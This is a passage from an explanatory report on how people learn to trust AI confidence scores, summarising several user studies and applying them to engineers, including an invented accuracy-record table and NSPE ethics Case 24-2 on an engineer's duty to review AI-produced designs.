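People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get feedback on its answers. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether a simulated AI was right, using only its stated confidence. Each person judged 50 answers and learned immediately after each judgement whether it was correct. With an overconfident AI, their judgements were right 55 per cent of the time in the first ten trials and 87 per cent in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62 per cent at first to 19 per cent by the end.

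Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the same formula as Platt scaling, which recalibrates confidence using a slope and a shift. After each result, the person in effect recalibrates the AI mentally by adjusting the shift, which reflects their general trust in the AI, and the slope, which reflects how much weight they give to its confidence.

The participants' task was much easier than an engineer's. The simulated AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a calculated AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 in most of the technical tests described earlier. When the researchers reversed the confidence, so that higher figures meant lower accuracy, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

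People may learn very little about how far to trust a model from using it, unless they find out whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. When they didn't, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48 per cent.

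The participants had little knowledge with which to catch a bad argument. In a preliminary test, students got 47 per cent of these two-option questions right, about what they would get by guessing. Engineers should do better in their own field, but they may not learn of an error, such as the wrong clearance for a switchboard, until months later, if ever.

### The model's record on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is. Its 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether someone earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. Four of the five groups had help from a statistical model, not a language model, that was right 80 per cent of the time. Everyone made 10 practice predictions and then 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they were right.

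| What people saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. The practical gain was modest, because accepting every prediction would have scored 80 per cent, one correct answer in 40 fewer than the best group.

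A later article based on this study, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving physicians an AI's record on similar earlier cases, because stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The study's results support this, but showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped at least as much. Another study, *Engaging with AI* (2025), found that showing an AI's confidence helped people decide when to follow it, while showing its past performance did not.

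Gurney and colleagues also describe the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results are less favourable. Half of the AI's eight wrong predictions came with a high figure for confidence or accuracy on similar people. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds of following these wrong predictions were about 1.9 times as high for people who saw the record and about 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence. The difference between 1.9 and 2.8 was not statistically significant. Both groups were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low, so they used the figures sensibly but were misled when a wrong prediction came with a high one.

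#### A record for an engineering team

An engineering team could build a similar record from the checks it already makes. For each checked answer, the team would note the type of question, the code and edition, the model version and prompt, the stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. When the model answered a new question, software would show its past results on questions of the same type. The table gives an invented example for one model and one edition of an electrical code.

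| Type of question | Checked | Right | Share right | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 120 | 114 | 95% | 90–98% |
| Values that are the same on every site | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Values that depend on the site layout | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |
| All questions | 190 | 162 | 85% | 80–90% |

Suppose the model gives a clearance of 3.5 feet for the switchboard with 95 per cent confidence. The clearance depends on the layout, and the model has been right on only 8 of 20 such questions, so its overall accuracy of 85 per cent makes that confidence look more plausible than it is. An engineer who has seen the third row would know to find out what faces the switchboard before using the figure.

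The team has to define the groups by features people can see before they know whether the answer is right. "Questions with a missing detail" would be a poor group, because the engineer may not notice that anything is missing. "Values that depend on the layout" would work, because the clause shows whether they do. Smaller groups resemble the new question more closely but contain fewer answers, so the likely range is wider. The team should also log routine or random checks, because checking only the answers that look suspicious will make the model seem less accurate than it is.

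### Engineering students

Tibbs, Tuvilleja and Reck (2026), in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, analysed short ungraded quizzes taken by 31 engineering students in a bioinstrumentation laboratory course. They presented the same statement to some students as output from ChatGPT and to others as a classmate's contribution.

Students were somewhat more reluctant to accept a true statement when it was attributed to ChatGPT, but they judged false statements about equally whatever the source. The difference for true statements may not be real, since one this large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten (p = 0.096). If the pattern holds, ChatGPT's name made students doubt correct information without helping them catch more errors. The effect seemed to come from particular students, and Tibbs and colleagues were collecting data from a larger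 class the following semester.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people followed language models more often than human advisers, 83 per cent of the time compared with 65 per cent. But the students read a single sentence with a source attached, while the people in these experiments had a conversation with a model that argued its case. Jones and colleagues found such conversations much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

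The students were better at judging their own knowledge. When they chose the highest of four levels of certainty, 86 per cent of their answers were right. On six of 13 questions, their certainty had an AUROC above 0.8. This slightly overstates their judgement, because the researchers dropped a 14th question on which the more certain students were more often wrong. The results still suggest that an engineer's own doubt about an answer is worth taking seriously, even if the model's stated confidence is high.

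### The professional duty to verify

A licensed engineer who uses a model's answer remains responsible for the work. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how its code of ethics applies to particular situations. The opinions come from its Board of Ethical Review, set up in 1954, according to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published*.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

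The Board approved of the engineer's thorough review of the report but criticised the engineer for omitting citations and for giving the client's information to the software without permission. It found the handling of the design unethical because the engineer had not kept "responsible charge". NSPE defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, with the engineer personally making or supervising the engineering decisions. Reviewing finished drawings without taking part in their development is not enough. The Board compares AI to an engineering intern, whose proposals the engineer should question and understand before accepting. It asks engineers to give AI's work "at least the same level of scrutiny" as work by people.

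#### What this means for a confidence score

The opinion doesn't mention confidence scores, but its reasoning mostly rules out using one in place of a review. If the engineer had skimmed the design because the software reported 95 per cent confidence, the plans would have had the same faults and the engineer would have understood the plans no better. The cost threshold can help an engineer decide how to spend checking time, but the engineer, not the model, remains responsible for a sealed drawing.

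A confidence score also covers only what the model has produced. The most serious fault in the case was that the design left out safety features, and a missing feature gets no score. However high the scores are, the engineer still has to check the design against a list of what the regulations require.

Engineers rely on other software without repeating every calculation by hand, and one could argue that they should be able to rely on a well-tested confidence threshold in the same way. In a 1990 case, the Board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design software if they prepared or directed the work, but it expected them to know the software's limitations. A record of the model's errors on similar questions would help an engineer meet that expectation, but the engineer would still have to judge whether a particular answer suits the site.

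Confidence can still help the engineer decide where to put extra effort, for example by arranging an independent calculation wherever the model's confidence is low. A reviewer who works out the answer before looking at the model's is less likely to be misled by it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

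Given the Board's concern about client information, a team may also need the client's consent to send questions from real projects to an outside model, even if only to record its accuracy. The opinion is less clear about whether engineers must tell clients they used AI. In the discussion, the Board says that the AI's large contribution warranted disclosure, but it concludes that engineers have no obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it, and recommends that they consider disclosing when AI plays a significant role.

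NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that these opinions are not legal advice and directs engineers to the federal, state and local laws that apply to them. An engineer outside the United States needs to check the rules of their own licensing body.
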